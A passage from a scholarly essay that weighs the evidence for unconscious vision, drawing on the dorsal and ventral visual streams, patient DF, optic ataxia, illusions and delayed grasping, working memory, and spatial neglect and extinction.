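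The Ebbinghaus experiments therefore give little support to the claim that a healthy dorsal stream computes size by itself. They don't show that conscious experience steers the hand, either. The same error could appear in grip and judgement because both depend on the same earlier signal, which need not be conscious when it reaches the hand.

### Illusions of distance and position

Other illusions give better evidence for separate processing. A hollow mask, seen from the front, looks like a normal face that sticks out. *Reexamining the Psychophysical Evidence for the Two Visual Streams* (Henke, 2024) describes how Króliczak and colleagues (2006) attached a small magnet to such a mask. When people drew the magnet's position, they placed it where it appeared to be. But when they quickly flicked it off, with goggles blocking their view from the start of the movement, their hands went to its real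 distance.

Bridgeman and colleagues (1997) showed people a target inside a frame for one second. An off-centre frame makes the target appear shifted the opposite way. People learned whether to point at the target or press a key for its position only after the display had disappeared, so they could not have attended to it differently for the two tasks. The frame affected their key presses considerably and their pointing much less. This result fits poorly with Milner and Goodale's theory, which holds that people have to rely on the ventral stream when they act after a delay. Either the information for pointing lasts longer than Milner and Goodale think, or the illusion affected pointing less for some other reason.

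Some illusions affect action as well as perception. The Müller-Lyer illusion, in which arrowheads change a line's apparent length, can also alter pointing and eye movements along the line, as de Brouwer et al. (2015) note. Henke thinks that illusions affect action most when they arise in early visual areas such as V1, which supply both streams. This is plausible, but it needs evidence, independent of the action results, about where each illusion arises. Otherwise anyone could defend the theory by claiming that every illusion that affects grasping arises early.

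The philosophers Briscoe and Schwenkler, who defend a role for conscious vision in guiding action, are among those who argue that the effects of illusions on action undermine the evidence for separate visual representations. Wayne Wu and others disagree, because the argument for separate representations requires only that an illusion affects action less than it affects perception. Henke agrees with Wu, arguing that if an illusion affects judgment and action differently under the same conditions, the representations behind them must differ, so a single replicable case is enough.

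Thor Grünbaum has questioned this inference, arguing that judgement and movement could start from the same representation and use it differently. To grasp a disc, for instance, a person might use the positions of its edges, which could be accurate even when its apparent size is wrong. Henke replies that Grünbaum would need a separate explanation of this kind for each other case, such as flicking at a hollow face or pointing at a target in a frame, and that separate representations are therefore the simpler theory. He considers the evidence for separate representations strong and the evidence for separate systems only moderate. Even if he is right that the representations are separate, the one that guides movement could still be conscious.

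### Corrections that people cannot suppress

Fast movements provide a more direct test of whether conscious intention controls action. In 2000, Pisella and colleagues found that people who pointed quickly made corrections they could not suppress. In movements longer than 300 milliseconds, voluntary control could fully override these corrections. IG, a patient with optic ataxia, made no fast automatic corrections, which suggests that these corrections depend on the dorsal stream.

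These findings concern control more than awareness. A person who can't stop his hand may still clearly see what it is responding to. To show that a correction comes before awareness, an experimenter would have to time both and allow for the time it takes to report. IG's results also suggest that the dorsal stream is necessary for fast corrections, but they don't show that it is sufficient.

Phillips (2021), in *Scepticism about Unconscious Perception is the Default Hypothesis*, compares the dorsal stream to an autopilot. He doubts that blindsight is unconscious, and he sets two conditions for any other example of unconscious perception. If people can discriminate a stimulus, an experimenter has to show that they are not simply cautious about reporting it. If they cannot, there has to be evidence that the perception belongs to the person and is not just processing somewhere in the nervous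 system. He thinks a movement correction that nobody can suppress fails this second condition, because the person cannot use the information to guide what they do.

Berger and Mylopoulos, in *Default Hypotheses in the Study of Perception*, answer that DF meets this condition. They say she moves slowly enough for her intentions to influence the movement, and they see no reason to think her intentions don't influence it. They add that much skilled behaviour is automatic and still counts as something the person does. Phillips replies that intentions influence slower movements in healthy people because conscious information has become available by then, and DF is supposed to lack that information.

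Phillips's reply is stronger on this point. Since DF can't tell two blocks apart by shape, she presumably couldn't follow an instruction to pick up only the wider one. A block's width can affect how she carries out a plan she already has without helping her choose one. This counts against the width having been broadcast in her workspace.

Berger and Mylopoulos also cited an experiment by Liu and Todorov (2007) in which people reached for targets that sometimes moved. When a target was easy to knock out of place, people learned to reach more slowly and to stop short when correcting for its movement. Even automatic corrections therefore seem to depend on what a person is trying to achieve. Phillips objects that an automatic pilot could balance stability against accuracy without using the person's intentions. The targets and their movements were also plainly visible, so we can learn little about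 unconscious vision from the experiment.

The underlying dispute is about who bears the burden of proof. Phillips places it on anyone who posits an unconscious signal, even in the case of DF, who he thinks might have used touch to guide her grasping. Berger and Mylopoulos answer that unconscious perception requires no second process, since the same process could be conscious at one time and unconscious at another. They also think that simplicity is a weak reason to prefer a theory, and that the line between what a person perceives and what the nervous system merely processes may be arbitrary. That line matters less for the workspace, because if an automatic pilot steers the hand without making its information available for planning or report, the processing is outside the workspace whether or not it counts as perception.

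### What the dorsal stream adds to experience

In 2001 the philosopher Andy Clark argued that research on the two streams refutes what he called the hypothesis of experience-based control, the intuitive idea that the same experience that lets us notice a mug also guides the hand towards it. On his view, conscious experience helps us to select a target and a kind of action but does not steer the movement. This fits Milner and Goodale's view that the ventral stream plans an action and the dorsal stream adjusts it as it unfolds. So even they do not claim that dorsal processing is enough for the whole of an ordinary action.

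Grasping at the edge of vision gives Clark's view some support. In a 1997 experiment by Goodale and Murphy, people reached for rectangular blocks 5 to 70 degrees away from where they were looking. At 70 degrees the blocks looked blurred and were hard to tell apart, but people grasped them about as well as at 5 degrees. If grasping depended on the detail in conscious experience, it should have been worse at 70 degrees. However, the participants still saw the blocks, and a blurred experience may contain enough information about an object's edges to place a finger and thumb. The result shows that grasping can be better than recognition, but not that experience contributes nothing to grasping.

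In *Are there unconscious perceptual processes?*, Brogaard (2011) argues instead that the dorsal stream plausibly contributes to experience. A round bracelet seen at an angle looks round but also, in a way, oval. When two trees are the same size, the nearer one looks bigger in one sense and the same size in another. Brogaard's reason is that we can notice the oval shape and the bigger size, which depend on where the viewer is, as does the information that the dorsal stream uses to guide the hand.

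She limits this contribution to what she calls the early dorsal stream, the visual areas V1, V2 and V3. On her account, information from the later part, in the parietal lobe, never reaches working memory and so never becomes conscious. She argues for a similar conclusion about blindsight. But the early areas also supply the ventral stream, so Milner and Goodale could easily accept that they contribute to experience. The ventral stream might also compute the oval appearance of a tilted bracelet itself, in which case we could experience that appearance without the dorsal stream.

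It is harder to settle whether the later dorsal stream contributes. Vittorio Gallese points to patients with neglect after damage to the circuits that connect the parietal lobe with areas that prepare movement. They fail to notice or reach for objects within arm's length on one side, though they often have no trouble with objects further away. He infers that some of the spatial representations we use for action are conscious. But damage to one area can impair two functions that use different information from it. Damage to the parietal part of the proposed workspace could also impair awareness without affecting the modules that guide the hand.

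The philosopher Wallhagen raised a different objection to Clark, questioning the inference from what people can report to what they experience. People might briefly experience the dorsal stream's constantly changing information, then lose it before they could remember or describe it. Unlike the caution that Phillips attributes to GY, this failure to report would persist even if an experimenter asked a better question, because the person would have nothing left to report by the time they answered. Milner and Goodale agree that the information fades quickly, but they think it was never conscious.

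## How quickly visuomotor information is lost before a delayed grasp

Milner and Goodale expect the dorsal stream's information to fade quickly because there is little benefit in keeping it. An object's position and orientation relative to the hand change whenever a person moves, so a grip computed a few seconds earlier may no longer fit. According to the real-time hypothesis, the brain instead computes the grip from current visual input just before the hand starts to move. A person grasping an object that has disappeared must rely on the ventral stream's stored percept, which lasts much longer.

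Supporters of the hypothesis disagree about how long the dorsal stream can retain visual information. Schenk and Hesse (2017), in *Do we have distinct systems for immediate and delayed actions?*, call the general idea "dorsal amnesia". They note that Milner and Goodale accepted that the dorsal stream could hold information for one or two seconds, whereas Westwood and Goodale argued in 2003 that the target must be visible while the brain programs the movement.

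A delay also tests whether information from the workspace guides DF's grasp. If the workspace holds a block's width and sends it to her hand but not to her judgement, she should be able to keep the width in mind for a few seconds.

### DF's grip after two seconds

Goodale, Jakobson and Keillor (1994), in *Differences in the Visual Control of Pantomimed and Natural Grasping Movements*, tested DF and ten healthy women with three flat blocks of equal area that were 2.5, 3.5 and 5 centimetres wide. They looked at a block for five seconds and closed their eyes. In one condition, the block was still there when they opened their eyes at a tone and picked it up. In the others, the experimenter took it away while their eyes were closed, and after 2 or 30 seconds they opened their eyes and pretended to pick it up from where it had been.

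When the block was present, DF's grips for the narrowest and widest blocks hardly overlapped. They overlapped completely after two seconds without it, and also after 30 seconds. The healthy women still opened their hands wider for wider blocks after both delays.

After the delay, DF still moved her hand roughly the right distance. She can see where an object is but not how wide it is, and she retained only the property she could see. The real-time hypothesis predicts this, but the blocks' positions differed by 10 to 20 centimetres and their widths by at most 2.5 centimetres, so a crude memory might preserve position and lose width. On the other hand, Hesse, Miller and Buckingham expected healthy people to remember size longer than position, because an object's size doesn't change as a person moves around it. If they are right, DF lost the property that normally lasts longer.

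When she imagined familiar objects, such as a hazelnut and a tennis ball, and mimed picking them up, her grip closely followed their real sizes (correlation 0.85), so her failure did not come from an inability to pretend. She could also show a width with her finger and thumb when the experimenters told her the measurement (0.78), but did much worse when she had to show the width of a block in front of her (0.10).

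Some information outlasts the view of the object. Goodale and colleagues mention unpublished tests in which DF still adjusted her grip when they blocked her sight of the object and her hand as soon as she began to move. In healthy people, the hand reaches its widest opening about half a second into the movement. DF's brain may have retained the object's width for that long, or it may have finished computing the motor command before the view disappeared.

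### Remembering and pretending

In the delayed trials, DF could not see the block and, as *Real-time vision, tactile cues, and visual form agnosia* points out, she also had nothing to touch. In Schenk's mirror experiment, removing touch alone disrupted her grip without any delay, so Schenk and Hesse argue that the 1994 result may have nothing to do with memory.

The healthy women's grips give some support to this suspicion. Their widest opening averaged 93 millimetres when they grasped a block and 85 after either delay. Yet Fukui and Inui (2013) report in *How Vision Affects Kinematic Properties of Pantomimed Prehension Movements* that people who reach for a real object without being able to see usually open their hands wider, presumably to leave a margin for error. Goodale and colleagues also found a narrower grip when people mimed a grasp, with no delay, beside a block that was still in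 view. It averaged 67 millimetres, compared with 74 for real grasps. The narrowing therefore seems to be a sign of pretending, and is weak evidence of how fast visual information decays.

DF also tried miming beside a visible block. Goodale and colleagues described her grips as extremely variable and only marginally better than after a delay. *The Role of Haptic Expectations in Reaching to Grasp*, a later review, reports instead that her grip reliably followed the block's size in this task. It suggests that her fingertips touched the table, which may have been enough to engage her dorsal stream. But the table was also there after a delay, when her grip did not follow size. If the later description is right, the sight of the block made the difference, which favours the real-time hypothesis.

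In 2014, Hesse and Schenk tested DF's memory with a task that did not require pretending. She posted a card through a slot immediately or after a delay, with or without visual feedback, and made no errors in any condition. Schenk and Hesse conclude that delayed action can be normal without an intact ventral stream, and that one such case is enough to refute the claim that it cannot.

This refutes the universal claim, but it is weaker evidence about shape. If posting a card does not require using the slot's angle, as Hesse and others later argued, DF may have succeeded by remembering positions, which she had also managed in 1994. Himmelbach and Karnath (2007), in *Optic Ataxia*, report that another patient with visual agnosia, SB, grasped accurately after a delay. However, SB's brain damage occurred early in life, when other areas can more easily take over a lost function.

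### Improvement with delay in optic ataxia

People with optic ataxia have a damaged dorsal stream and a largely intact ventral one. The real-time hypothesis therefore predicts that waiting will improve their movements, because it forces them to use the healthier stream. Milner and others tested this with AT, a woman with damage to both parietal lobes who made large errors when she pointed at small lights. *A paradoxical improvement of misreaching in optic ataxia* (1999) reports that she became more accurate when she had to wait five seconds, whereas healthy people do not.

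In *Grasping the past* (2001), Milner, Dijkerman and colleagues examined grip in IG, the patient who made no fast automatic corrections in Pisella's pointing experiment. They placed blocks to one side of where she was looking. When she grasped a block immediately, its width explained only 8 per cent of the variation in her grip. When she saw a block, waited five seconds and then pretended to grasp it, its width explained 40 per cent.

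The researchers had expected IG to do badly if the block was still there after the wait, because they assumed she would use what was in front of her. She did fairly badly in her first session, but in the second, the block's width explained 43 per cent of the variation in her grip. To find out why she had improved, they secretly swapped the widest and narrowest blocks during the wait on a quarter of trials. IG opened her hand wide for a narrow block if she had seen a wide one before the wait. Six healthy people ignored the earlier block and fitted their grip to the one in front of them.

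IG was using a remembered percept rather than the object she could see. This shows that a percept a person can report and remember can set the width of a grip. Grip control may therefore be able to use information broadcast by the workspace, even if it normally relies on a dedicated route. But IG seems to have learned the strategy during testing. The healthy people's behaviour also doesn't prove that they had lost the earlier measurement, since a fresh look would have replaced it anyway.

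### Illusions after a delay

Researchers have used illusions in healthy people to detect a change from dorsal to ventral control of grasping. If size illusions affect only the ventral stream, they should start to affect grip once it depends on memory. Hu and Goodale (2000), in *Grasping after a delay shifts size-scaling from absolute to relative metrics*, paired a target block with a larger or smaller one. The second block had no reliable effect on immediate grips. After a five-second delay, people opened their hands wider when the second block had been smaller than the target.

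Westwood and Goodale tested whether time or the loss of sight caused this change. According to Himmelbach and Karnath, the illusion affected grip if the target disappeared at the signal to move, and a longer wait had no additional effect. Westwood and Goodale concluded that control passes suddenly to the ventral stream when the target is not visible.

People who can see both their hand and the target can correct a mistaken grip as they reach, so the illusion's effect will look smaller whenever vision remains available. Franz, Hesse and Kollath (2009), in *Visual illusions, delayed grasping, and memory*, also found that the Müller-Lyer illusion had a larger effect after a delay. But they attributed the increase to the loss of visual feedback during the movement, not to the demands on memory. On their account, one estimate of size guides the hand throughout, and people only lose the chance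 to correct their grip.

The real-time hypothesis depends on the brief interval between the signal and the start of the movement, when the brain is supposed to compute the grip. A fair test compares a target that disappears at the signal with one that disappears when the hand starts to move, because the hand is out of sight in both. If the illusion is no larger when the target disappears at the signal, there is no sign of a switch between streams. Healthy people's grips often show size illusions even without a delay, as the Ebbinghaus replication found, so an increase after a delay is also weaker evidence for a switch than it seemed in 2000.

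### A switch or a gradual loss

The disagreement is easier to judge from the way error should change with delay. If visual information decays at a constant rate, the error in a grip after $t$ seconds is:

$$E(t) = E_{\text{late}} - (E_{\text{late}} - E_0)\,e^{-t/\tau}$$

Here $E_0$ is the error with no delay, $E_{\text{late}}$ is the error after a long one, and $\tau$ is the time the remaining information takes to fall to 37 per cent. The curve rises steeply and then levels off, whereas a switch produces a step.

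| Account | Healthy people | DF | Optic ataxia |
|---|---|---|---|
| Switch when sight is lost | Error jumps at once, then stays nearly level | Grip stops following width at once | Error drops at once, then stays nearly level |
| Dorsal memory of one or two seconds, then a switch | Error jumps after one or two seconds | Grip follows width until then | Error drops after one or two seconds |
| One fading memory | Error rises steeply, then levels off | Grip follows width less and less | Error rises, as in healthy people |
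| Gradual shift from dorsal to ventral information | Error rises smoothly | Grip follows width less and less | Error falls smoothly |

Goodale and colleagues' experiment can't separate these accounts, because it tested no delays between zero and two seconds. The similar results at 2 and 30 seconds fit a step-like loss, but they would also fit a gradual loss if $\tau$ were half a second, because 98 per cent of the information would then be gone by two seconds.

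Studies with shorter delays suggest that the change is gradual. In a study of eye movements that Goodale and colleagues cite, Gnadt and others found more errors when the target had been gone for only a tenth of a second, and the errors grew as the delay increased to two seconds. Schenk and Hesse report that in a 2009 experiment by Hesse and Franz, hiding the scene at the start of a grasp made the grasp considerably less accurate, while further delays of up to five seconds had smaller effects. In *Grasping remembered objects* (2010), Hesse and Franz found that exponential decay described such changes well, with no need to assume a separate memory-based system.

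But a single fading memory cannot explain why people with optic ataxia improve after a delay. In 2005, Himmelbach and Karnath tested two of these patients with delays from 0 to 10 seconds, and their pointing errors fell gradually over the whole range. This fits a gradual shift between two sources of information better than either a single memory or a sudden switch. It isn't conclusive, because the average error would also fall smoothly if control switched suddenly to the ventral stream at different times on different trials, such as after two seconds on some and six on others. At intermediate delays, sudden switches would produce one cluster of large errors and one of small errors, whereas a mixture of information would produce errors in between.

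### Both streams during a delay

Cohen and colleagues (2009) used magnetic pulses to interfere with each visual stream while healthy people grasped objects. Pulses to the front of the intraparietal sulcus, in the dorsal stream, disturbed both immediate and delayed grasping, but pulses to the lateral occipital cortex, the shape area that DF has lost, disturbed only delayed grasping. *How do the two visual streams interact with each other?* describes this result as clear support for Milner and Goodale.

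The details are less convincing. Schenk and Hesse point out that neither kind of stimulation significantly changed the hand's widest opening, the usual measure of whether size information has reached the hand. Stimulating the shape area made people open their hands faster in delayed grasping. It is hard to see why losing the source of size information would make the hand open faster without changing how wide it opens.

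In *Human fMRI Reveals That Delayed Action Re-Recruits Visual Perception* (Singhal, Monaco and colleagues, 2013), people saw an object lit for a quarter of a second and then waited in darkness for 18 seconds. They had prepared either to grasp the object or to touch it with their knuckles, and at a signal they carried out that action or abandoned it. When they acted, the lateral occipital cortex and early visual areas became active again, although there was nothing to see. Several areas involved in grasping, including the front of the intraparietal sulcus and the premotor cortex, stayed active during the wait.

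Singhal and colleagues propose that the dorsal stream keeps a rough plan and that the brain retrieves the visual details when it is time to move. Their experiment can't show that retrieval is specific to delayed action, since the shape area also takes part in some immediate grasps. Participants also touched the object, and the lateral occipital cortex can respond to shapes felt by hand.

The sustained parietal activity is hard to reconcile with the idea that the dorsal stream has no memory. Monkeys' parietal neurons also keep firing for several seconds while the animals wait to act. In a 2003 experiment that Himmelbach and Karnath review, a magnetic pulse to people's parietal cortex 300 milliseconds after a target appeared changed where they pointed about three seconds later. *Interactions between dorsal and ventral streams for controlling skilled grasp* concludes that the two streams work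 together in delayed grasping. The dorsal stream might hold information only with ventral support, which would explain both the sustained activity and DF's failure.

### Holding information across a gap

The workspace theorists Dehaene and Naccache argue that keeping a representation active long enough to connect it with something later requires conscious access. Their evidence comes from conditioning, in which a person or animal learns that one stimulus predicts another. In delay conditioning, the first stimulus is still present when the second arrives, whereas in trace conditioning a gap separates them.

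In *Classical conditioning and brain systems*, Clark and Squire (1998) played two sounds to volunteers watching a silent film. One sound came before a puff of air to the eye. When that sound continued until the puff, people learned to blink in advance whether or not they had noticed the connection. When it ended half a second or a second before the puff, only those who had noticed the connection learned to blink in advance. People with amnesia after damage to the hippocampus learned when the sound and puff overlapped, but not when there was a gap between them.

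Some researchers doubt that the gap is what makes awareness necessary. Lovibond and Shanks argued in a 2002 review that questions asked after an experiment can miss knowledge people had during it, so learning that seems unconscious may not be. In *I Think, Therefore Eyeblink*, Weidemann, Satkunarajah and Lovibond (2016) found that people who were unaware of the connection between the stimuli failed to learn it even when the stimuli came close together. Bekinschtein and colleagues (2009) reported that some patients diagnosed as being in a vegetative state could learn across a gap. Either those patients had some undetected consciousness, or trace conditioning can occur without it.

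In addition, Clark and Squire's volunteers heard both sounds. Their results therefore concern awareness of how two events are related, not awareness of the events themselves, and can't show whether a brain can hold on to something it never consciously perceived.

Experiments on unconscious working memory address that question directly. In *Working memory without consciousness*, Soto, Mäntylä and Silvanto (2011) flashed a tilted pattern and masked it so that people often reported seeing nothing. Five seconds later, people could still judge better than chance whether a second pattern was tilted clockwise or anticlockwise from the unseen one. In *A theory of working memory without consciousness or sustained activity*, Trübutschek, Marti, Dehaene and colleagues (2017) found that people could also indicate an unseen target's location after several seconds, without the sustained brain activity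 that accompanied conscious memories. They suggested that temporary changes in the connections between neurons had stored the location.

Critics object that people might see more than they admit, or guess at once and consciously remember the guess. The missing brain activity is evidence against the second possibility, though a weak conscious memory might be hard to detect. In 2019, Trübutschek and others asked people to mentally rotate the location of an unseen target before answering. Participants did better than chance, but the brain activity typical of conscious processing returned during the rotation. Unconscious storage may therefore be passive, and transforming what is stored may require conscious access.

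If DF had kept a block's width in memory for several seconds, that would not have shown that the width was in her workspace, because a passive store might have held it. Her failure is more informative, because she was trying to remember the block, and anything in her workspace should have been available for her to hold. Unless the lack of touch explains her failure, the failure is evidence against partial broadcast of the width and for a dedicated route with a very short memory.

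## What neglected and extinguished stimuli still influence

People with spatial neglect fail to notice, look for or respond to things on the side of space opposite a brain injury, usually the left. *Unconscious knowledge* describes patients who leave the food on the left of their plate, shave only the right side of the face and write only on the right of a sheet of paper. Some find the name of the disorder annoying because, as far as they can tell, there is no left side to neglect. People with neglect can often report something they missed once someone draws their attention to it, whereas DF cannot make out a block's shape however long she looks at it.

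Extinction is a narrower problem and can occur without neglect. A doctor tests for it by moving a finger on the patient's left, on the right, or on both sides at once. The patient notices either finger alone but reports only the right one when both move. Blindness can't explain this, since the patient sees the left finger when it moves alone. Patients miss the left stimulus in a pair on some trials and report it on others, so an experimenter can compare seen and unseen presentations of the same stimulus.

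### Damage that spares early vision

Neglect usually follows a stroke in the lower part of the right parietal lobe, particularly where it meets the temporal lobe. Most such strokes result from a blockage in the middle cerebral artery, which supplies the side of the brain. V1 lies at the back of the brain and gets most of its blood from another artery, so it often survives. Damage to the left hemisphere causes lasting neglect less often, probably because both hemispheres process the right side of space.

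Broken connections may contribute to neglect as much as damaged cortex does. The superior longitudinal fasciculus is a bundle of fibres that links the parietal and frontal lobes. When Thiebaut de Schotten and colleagues (2005) stimulated it during brain surgery, patients who were marking the middle of horizontal lines began to mark too far to the right. *Spatial neglect after subcortical stroke may reflect cortico-cortical disconnection*, a 2025 study, analyses 43 people whose strokes damaged structures deep in the right hemisphere but left no visible damage in the cortex. Neglect in such patients may come from lost communication between areas of cortex that look healthy on a scan. Workspace theorists assign broadcasting to much the same parietal and frontal network, and *Visual consciousness explained by its impairments* includes neglect among the disorders that a workspace model can explain.

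Most researchers think the underlying problem is in spatial selection. Objects in a scene compete for attention, and after right parietal damage those on the left compete at a disadvantage. Posner and colleagues showed this in 1984 by asking patients with parietal damage to press a key when a target appeared. The patients responded at nearly normal speed when a cue had already drawn their attention to the target's position on the affected side, but very slowly when the cue had drawn it to the other side.

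A simpler possible explanation of extinction is that signals from the left arrive late, but this doesn't fit all the evidence. Consistent with a delay, Rorden and colleagues (1997) found that two patients judged an event on the right to have come first unless the one on the left led by more than 200 milliseconds. But Baylis, Simon and colleagues (2002), in *Visual extinction with double simultaneous stimulation*, found that patients missed the left stimulus most often when both appeared at the same time. If the delay alone caused extinction, giving the right stimulus a longer lead should have made extinction worse.

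### The burning house

Marshall and Halligan (1988) showed PS, a woman with left neglect, two drawings of a house, one above the other. They were identical except that flames came out of the left side of one. PS said they were the same. When asked which house she would rather live in, she thought the question was silly, but she chose the one without flames on 14 of 17 trials. Someone choosing at random would do this less than 1 per cent of the time.

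Bisiach and Rusconi (1990) found that some patients consistently preferred the *burning* house. These patients must have registered some difference between the drawings, but evidently not as a danger, so we can't safely conclude that PS's brain understood that one house was on fire.

In *Burning houses revisited*, Moore, Hobden and colleagues (2025) ran a much larger test with 54 stroke survivors, 21 of whom had neglect. The patients said whether two pictures were the same and then which they preferred. In some pairs one picture had flames on one side, and in others it had only shading. By the preregistered criteria, only one patient reliably preferred the intact pictures while calling the pairs identical, and that patient did not have neglect. With adjusted criteria, the researchers found five more, one of whom showed signs of neglect. All six avoided the shaded pictures much as they avoided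 the burning ones.

The preference is rare among people with neglect, and it may have little to do with fire. Flames and shading both make a picture look less tidy, which could put someone off without their knowing why. A consistent preference is also more likely to turn up by chance when 54 people are tested. PS may well have been influenced by something she could not report, but her choices are poor evidence that she had processed its meaning.

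### Comparing pictures that patients cannot name

Volpe, LeDoux and Gazzaniga's *Information processing of visual stimuli in an "extinguished" field* (1979) describes four patients with parietal tumours who were shown one item on each side at the same time. They could accurately say whether the items matched, although they often couldn't name the left one and sometimes denied that anything had been there.

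Farah, Monheit and Wallace objected in 1991 that comparing two pictures takes less information than naming one. To see how large the difference can be, suppose the pictures show objects drawn from 16 that differ in four features, each with two values, such as round or long and light or dark. The patient sees the right-hand object clearly but only some features of the left-hand one. The objects match on half the trials, and she says "different" if she notices a mismatch and "same" otherwise.

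| Features of the left object that she picks up | Left object named correctly | Comparisons correct |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6% | 50% |
| One | 13% | 77% |
| Two | 25% | 90% |
| Three | 50% | 97% |
| All four | 100% | 100% |

With two features, she would name only a quarter of the objects but get nine in ten comparisons right. Explaining this would not require a separate unconscious process.

Farah and colleagues tested this idea in two ways. When they put a translucent sheet over the left half of the display, healthy people showed the same pattern as the patients, comparing pictures well but naming the left ones badly. They also let patients identify the left picture by choosing between two alternatives, which needs about as little information as a comparison. The patients then did no better at comparing the pictures than at identifying the left one.

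*Levels of processing for visual stimuli in an "extinguished" field* (1992) answers part of this objection. It concerns EM, a woman who had lost part of her right temporal lobe in an operation for epilepsy. She could name the object in a single photograph shown for 150 milliseconds on either side, but when two photographs appeared together, she often could not name the object in the left one. She could still judge better than chance whether the two objects had the same name, even when the photographs showed one object from different viewpoints or two different-looking objects of the same kind.

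A crude match between outlines would not be enough for this, so EM's brain had extracted something about what kind of thing was on the left. But she may have had only partial information. If she knew the left-hand object was some sort of animal, she could tell it wasn't a chair and still be unable to name it.

### Priming by unseen pictures and words

Priming experiments avoid the comparison problem because patients respond only to something they can see. *Some Recent Developments in the Neurobiology of Consciousness* (Berlucchi, 2003) describes an experiment by Berti and Rizzolatti (1992) in which patients pressed one key if a picture on the right showed an animal and another if it showed a fruit. They were faster when a picture on the neglected left side belonged to the same category, even if it showed a different animal or fruit. An unrelated picture did not speed them up. The patients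 denied that there had been anything on the left.

The unseen picture must have been classified as an animal or a fruit, but its effect may not have gone much further. The patients were already prepared to press a certain key for animals, and an unseen animal could have triggered that key press directly, as unseen numbers can in healthy people.

McGlinchey-Berroth and colleagues (1993) showed patients with neglect a picture on one side and a meaningless filler on the other, then a string of letters in the centre, and asked whether the letters formed a word. The correct answer was "word" whether or not the word was related to the picture, so the picture could not prompt the right key. Patients still responded faster to related words, and pictures on the neglected left side helped about as much as pictures on the right. Làdavas and colleagues reported a similar effect in the same year using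 written words on the neglected side.

McGlinchey-Berroth and colleagues also asked patients to pick which of two pictures had just appeared on the left, and the patients did no better than chance. This result is the best answer to Farah's objection. Choosing between two pictures takes little information, and because the choice was forced, a cautious criterion for reporting a picture can't explain the failure. However, the patients had to remember the picture for a moment, and a test of a few patients could easily miss a small ability to tell the pictures apart.

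A version of the exclusion task gives a less impressive picture of what survives. Patients saw a picture on one side and a filler on the other, followed by the first few letters of a word. In the inclusion condition they had to complete the word with the picture's name, and in the exclusion condition they had to use a different name. The usual analysis of such tasks assumes that a picture can influence the answer consciously, with probability $C$, or without awareness, with probability $U$, and that the two influences are independent:

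$$\text{inclusion} = C + U(1 - C)$$

$$\text{exclusion} = U(1 - C)$$

Subtracting the second rate from the first gives $C$, because only conscious information helps people to avoid a name. The patients showed no awareness of pictures on the left, and the unconscious influence of those pictures was also weaker than normal. For pictures on the right, awareness was reduced but the unconscious influence was intact. Pictures on the left therefore seem to be processed more weakly from the start, though the equal priming in McGlinchey-Berroth's experiment had not suggested this.

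Some experiments have found no influence. One patient had seemed to say "no" unusually quickly in a search task when the target was on her neglected side, which suggested that her brain had detected the target even though she denied it was there. *The Effect of Stimulus Duration and Motor Response in Hemispatial Neglect* reports four tests, with spoken and manual answers and with limited and unlimited viewing time. In all four, patients took as long to answer "no" when they missed a target on the neglected side as when there was no target. This is evidence against fast denial but weaker evidence against priming, because the speed of a "no" depends mostly on when the patient gives up searching, and a stimulus could activate its meaning without changing that.

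### Obstacles and illusions

Most patients with left neglect who reach between two objects still steer clear of the one on the left. But when asked to point to the middle of the gap, they tend to ignore the left object and point too far to the right. In *Avoidance of obstacles in the absence of visual awareness*, McIntosh, McClements and colleagues (2004) tested a man who had extinction after damage to the right temporal and parietal lobes. When he reached past obstacles, he avoided the left one just as much whether or not he could report it.

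This comparison is cleaner than most in neglect research, because the obstacle, the patient and the task stayed the same and only his report varied. The result resembles DF's ability to grasp blocks she can't describe, and McIntosh and colleagues suggest that the upper part of the parietal lobe, which his injury had spared, guided his hand. In a related experiment, a patient reached for a known target in a darkened room while a small light on his hand sometimes came on briefly. The light made his reaching more accurate even when another light had extinguished it and he said he had not seen it. Both results fit a dedicated route for movement, which would operate the same way whether or not the workspace had received the information.

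Unseen parts of an object can also change how a person perceives the rest. In the Judd illusion, arrowheads that point the same way at both ends of a line shift its apparent middle. The 2024 review *Seeing without a Scene* reports that this illusion and the Müller-Lyer illusion can occur in patients who are unaware of the shapes that cause them. Patients also use symmetry on the neglected side to separate a figure from its background. *Consciousness and information integration* (Brogaard, Chomanski and Gatzia, 2020) cites neglect as evidence that the brain can integrate features without producing an experience of them, contrary to integrated information theory.

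A route dedicated to movement can't easily explain the illusions, because they affect a conscious judgement. But the unseen arrowheads could have this effect without entering the workspace, by distorting the representation of the line in visual cortex. The workspace would then receive a representation with the line's middle already in the wrong place.

These results also bear on what has gone wrong in neglect. *Seeing without a Scene* proposes that the brain fails to update objects' locations properly, so location information becomes unreliable and the objects drop out of awareness. *The Neuropsychology of Feature Binding and Conscious Perception*, a 2018 review, points out that patients still process many spatial properties implicitly, and concludes that no single missing feature explains why people are unaware of a stimulus. The patient who avoided unseen obstacles had accurate information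 about where they were. If unreliable location information causes neglect, it must therefore belong to a different representation from the one used to avoid obstacles, such as one that records how objects are arranged in a scene.

### Brain responses to missed stimuli

Rees and colleagues (2000) scanned a man with extinction after damage to his right parietal lobe. When he missed a picture on the left, the visual cortex of his right hemisphere, including V1, still responded in a similar way to when he saw a single picture.

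Vuilleumier and colleagues (2001) compared missed and reported faces in a patient with neglect and extinction. Missed faces still activated V1 and the inferior temporal cortex, and produced the electrical response that normally appears about 170 milliseconds after a face is shown. Reported faces produced stronger activity in V1, the face-sensitive areas of both hemispheres and the left parietal lobe. Activity in visual, parietal and frontal areas was also more closely linked when the patient reported a face.

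This is roughly what workspace theory predicts. The visual system registered a face even on unreported trials, and the further change on reported trials involved long-distance communication. However, V1 was also more active on reported trials, so the visual signal may simply have been stronger. As with the monkeys that reported faint spots, some of the parietal and frontal activity could also have come from making the report.

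Marzi and colleagues (2001) found that extinguished stimuli did not evoke P1 and N1, two early electrical brain responses that healthy people show when stimuli appear on both sides. In some patients, the visual signal may therefore already be weak within the first 200 milliseconds, so it is risky to assume that missed stimuli are fully processed and lack only attention in every patient with extinction.

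### How report can return

In some experiments, patients regain the ability to report the left side even though nothing there has changed. People with neglect usually mark the middle of a line too far to the right, but Riddoch and Humphreys (1983) found that this error shrank when patients first had to name a letter at the line's left end. Robertson and colleagues (1998) found that patients became aware of events on the left about half a second later than events on the right, and that a warning sound corrected this imbalance. The sound did not indicate where to look, so general alertness must affect how well the left side competes.

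Patients with neglect can also respond to stimuli on the left once nothing on the right competes for their attention. When asked to cross out lines scattered over a page, they cross out only those on the right. If they erase the lines instead, the erased lines can no longer hold their attention, and *Unconscious mental imagery* reports that they eventually erase the ones on the left too.

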